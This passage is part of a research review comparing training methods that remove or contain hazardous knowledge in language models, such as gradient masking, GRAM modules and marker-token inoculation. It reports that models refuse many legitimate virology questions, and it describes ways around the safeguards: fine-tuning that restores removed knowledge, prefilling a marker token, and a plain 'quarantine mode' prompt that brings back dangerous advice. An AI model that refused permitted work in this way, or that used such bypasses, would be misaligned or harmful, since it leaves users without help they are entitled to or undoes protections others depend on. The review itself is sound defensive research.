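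The evidence so far is encouraging but incomplete. While training a 303-million-parameter model, Cloud and colleagues routed the token "California" to a single number in its activations. After training, that number was also linked to "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed.

Shilov and colleagues fed unlabeled Spanish text to a model they had trained with complete labels. Relative to their size, the forget parameters received much larger updates from Spanish than from English, as absorption predicts. But the retain parameters received updates of similar size from both languages. The researchers suggest that the direction of these updates, which they did not measure, may matter more than their size.

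### Removing biology from Wikipedia

The Spanish test used artificial labelling errors. To test more realistic errors, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. They took their labels from Wikipedia's topic classifier, which assigns topics to whole articles, so articles on medicine or chemistry could still contain unlabelled biology.

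The researchers compared masking with two document filters, a weak one that dropped only biology articles and a strict one that also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. Both filtered models trained for as many steps as the unfiltered one, so their training included more of the remaining text.

The researchers report the results as compute penalties, which the table converts to compute slowdowns. A slowdown of 1 means no change from the unfiltered model.

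| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 20 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Strict filter | 25 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Selective gradient masking | 100 | 1.6 | 1.05 |

Masking removed more biology knowledge than the strict filter did and damaged knowledge of medicine, chemistry and environmental science much less. The weak filter damaged those subjects least but left more biology knowledge in the model. Masking was the only method that made the model worse at general knowledge, by about as much as training with 5% less compute would. The researchers found the same pattern when they removed military history instead.

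The 100-fold slowdown is uncertain. The smallest unfiltered model had 34 million parameters and used about 1/56 of the largest model's compute, so any estimate above 56-fold relies on extending the fitted line past the data. The original 99% penalty is also rounded, and an unrounded value between 98.5% and 99.5% could mean a slowdown from 67-fold to 200-fold.

Masking made the model about as hard to retrain as filtering did. The attacker fine-tuned each model on an equal mixture of biology and other articles until it matched the unfiltered model's biology loss:

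| Method | Biology tokens to recovery |
|---|---|
| RMU on an unfiltered model | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

The weak filter and masking differed by only 25 steps out of 350. Part of that gap may have come from masking's damage to general knowledge, since models trained with the two methods recovered in about the same time when their general knowledge was similar.

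These models needed hundreds of times more tokens to recover than Glarou and Jaggi's document-filtered models. This is probably because the unfiltered Wikipedia model, unlike the unfiltered medical models, had trained on the same kind of article used in the test, so the attacker had a much larger performance gap to close.

### Serving several versions of one model

A company that keeps its weights private could give trusted users the model with its forget parameters intact. But with the settings above, that version would not be very useful. It learned biology only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 15% of the compute, because the flagged articles could change so few parameters.

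Shilov and colleagues tried looser settings, which used more forget parameters and let biology articles change some shared ones. The full version had a biology penalty of 30%. Deleting the forget parameters raised the penalty to 88%, compared with about 95% for filtering. A developer who wants both versions to work well therefore has to accept less thorough removal.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) introduces GRAM, a method that gives each restricted subject its own removable module. GRAM adds several small MLPs beside the main MLP in each layer. Text on a restricted subject always trains that subject's module but changes the shared parameters only part of the time. During training on general text, GRAM sometimes switches on a random module so that the model works with or without it.

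The researchers used GRAM to train an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. One training run produced a general version and a version for each subject, which would take five runs with document filtering. These versions performed about as well as the filtered models. GRAM's results also stayed close to those of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, though the researchers trained the two largest sizes only once.

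GRAM did better than filtering when half the training data had no labels. On the removed subjects, the GRAM model had the same loss as an unfiltered model 60% of the way through training. For filtering, the figure was 85%. GRAM's advantage is clear, but even the GRAM model had not lost much of its ability to predict text on removed subjects such as virology.

When the labels were complete, a simpler method worked about as well as GRAM. The researchers trained a model on filtered data, froze it, and trained a small set of added weights (a LoRA adapter) for each subject. Performance dropped when they combined adapters, but not when they combined GRAM's modules. A developer with complete labels could therefore start with adapters, unless users need several subjects at once.

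Cloud worked on all three studies, so they are not independent tests of the idea. Roland and colleagues do not know whether instruction tuning or other later training would weaken the separation between modules.

### Marking hazardous sentences

In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) argue that a model can refuse more precisely if it has learned the answers it must withhold. Their method, Token Inoculation, starts with a finished chat model and adds two stages of training.

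The first stage continues pretraining on 5,000 papers from the WMDP-Bio forget set, mixed with Wikipedia text. A program scores each sentence by whether its wording is closer to sentences about manipulation or to clinical ones. It puts a special marker token before each sentence that scores above a threshold (40.5% of the sentences in the papers). The model trains on the whole text, but the program masks the loss on the marker so that the model does not learn to write it.

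In the second stage, the researchers fine-tune the model on 2,000 hazardous questions, each with the marker just before the answer. They also include 500 of the same questions with no marker and a refusal in place of the answer, plus about 7,000 ordinary examples. The marker is absent when the model is in use, so the model should refuse hazardous questions.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters. The second column averages the biology, virology and non-science parts of MMLU.

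| Training | WMDP-Bio | MMLU selection |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original chat model | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% |
| Refusal training without the hazardous answers | 1.9% | 47.9% |
| RMU | 22.9% | 72.7% |

Token Inoculation kept 93% of the original MMLU score and cut accuracy on hazardous questions to about 18%. Across the five models tested, accuracy on hazardous questions ranged from 17% to 30%, and the share of the MMLU score kept ranged from 78% to 101%.

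The model's accuracy on hazardous questions is below chance because refusals count as wrong answers. The knowledge is still in the weights, and the fine-tuning also gives the model practice in producing hazardous answers. Anyone with the weights could put the marker at the start of the model's answer or fine-tune the refusals away.

Lee and colleagues therefore recommend the method only for models that a company runs on its own servers, where users cannot write the start of the answer. Typing the marker into a question raised the refusal rate on WMDP-Bio from 86.3% to 88.8%, so it did not help users get around the refusals.

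The researchers also had the models write open-ended answers. The marked model refused 88% of hazardous questions and 30% of the virology questions from MMLU, which it was supposed to answer. A model given ordinary refusal training refused 95% and 48%, respectively. Marking was more selective, but it still led the model to refuse many legitimate questions.

To test whether knowledge makes refusal more precise, the researchers varied the share of correct answers in the fine-tuning data from 30% to 100%. Models that kept more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing hazardous questions without refusing harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.54 over 24 runs. This supports the argument that a model needs to know a subject to draw fine distinctions within it, though the correlation is only moderate.

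Most of the benefit may come from the second stage. The researchers' combined score for safety and usefulness (from 0 to 1) was 0.70 when they marked nothing during the first stage and 0.83 with the best threshold. They have not tried marking text from the start of pretraining.

### Marking a setting for unsafe behaviour

A marker can also try to contain behaviour that a model picks up later. Training data sometimes teach a useful skill together with a bad habit, and removing the examples would lose both. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to prepare a model so that only the useful part would spread. (O'Brien also led *Deep Ignorance*.)

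The researchers trained a 120-billion-parameter base model from NVIDIA on 300 million tokens of synthetic documents mixed with an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text. The documents described AI systems that behave badly in a "quarantine" mode, named by a new token, and normally everywhere else. After training the model to chat, the researchers fine-tuned it on about 18,000 examples of dangerous financial, medical and sports advice, with the token in the system prompt. They then tested it without the token.

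The rate of dangerous advice was 21% with the artificial documents, compared with 49% for a model that had the same instructions but not the documents. On broader tests of bad behaviour, the rate fell from 41% to 17%. Harmless traits in the same training examples, such as writing in German, still carried over.

The protection was easy to undo by accident. Telling the model in ordinary words that it was in "quarantine mode" brought the rates back up to 51% and 37%. Using 1.8 billion tokens of the artificial documents worked less well than using 300 million. The method was also unreliable in the 30-billion-parameter and 550-billion-parameter versions of the model.

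O'Brien, Young and colleagues cannot explain these results. Bad behaviour also fell, by 9 points on dangerous advice and 13 points on the broader tests, with documents in which the quarantine mode made an AI talk about baking or the Golden Gate Bridge, or changed nothing. So part of the effect does not depend on what the documents say about safety.

Inoculation prompting, a simpler method that doesn't use the artificial documents, did as well or better in most of the tests. It adds an instruction to give harmful advice while the model is being fine-tuned and leaves that instruction out afterward. Neither method is designed to remove knowledge, so neither can replace a filter that removes weapons research.

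### Choosing a method

A developer who plans to publish the weights needs the knowledge to be absent, which rules out marking. Filtering is the simplest option if the classifier finds nearly all the unwanted text. If it misses a large share, selective gradient masking may remove more of the knowledge, though its main tests used models of at most 254 million parameters. The developer must remove the forget parameters before publishing the weights, or anyone could use them.

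Marking suits a company that keeps its weights private and wants the model to answer harmless questions about a dangerous subject. The company should still expect the model to refuse some legitimate questions, and it has to protect the weights as carefully as those of an unfiltered model.

| Method | Aim | Labels | Publishing the weights | Compute cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | Absence of knowledge | Document labels; the model learns normally from misses | Possible, but retraining can restore the subject | Under 1% of training for the weapons-biology filter |
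| Loss masking | Absence of expression, and of much of the knowledge | Token labels, which can come from a classifier trained on document labels | Possible, with the same risk | Running the classifier, plus processing masked tokens |
| Placeholder replacement | Absence of knowledge | As for loss masking, but false alarms do more damage | Possible; harder to retrain than document filtering | As for loss masking |
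| Document filtering with suppression | Absence of knowledge | Document labels, with few false alarms in the suppressed text | Possible; slowest to match an unfiltered model on PubMed text | About 2% more training |
| Selective gradient masking | Absence of knowledge after deletion | Tolerates many misses in small models | Only after deleting the forget parameters | About 5% on general knowledge, plus labelling |
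| GRAM | A choice of subjects for each group of users | Works better than filtering with half the labels missing | Only after deleting the restricted modules | About one training run for all versions |
| Token Inoculation | Absence of expression | Sentence scores that match the questions to refuse | Unsuitable, because the knowledge remains | Short extra training of a finished model |
| Inoculation Midtraining | Absence of unsafe behaviour | The developer must know which later training data are unsafe | Unsuitable as a defence, because ordinary prompts can bring the behaviour back | 600 million extra tokens in the main test, plus writing the documents |
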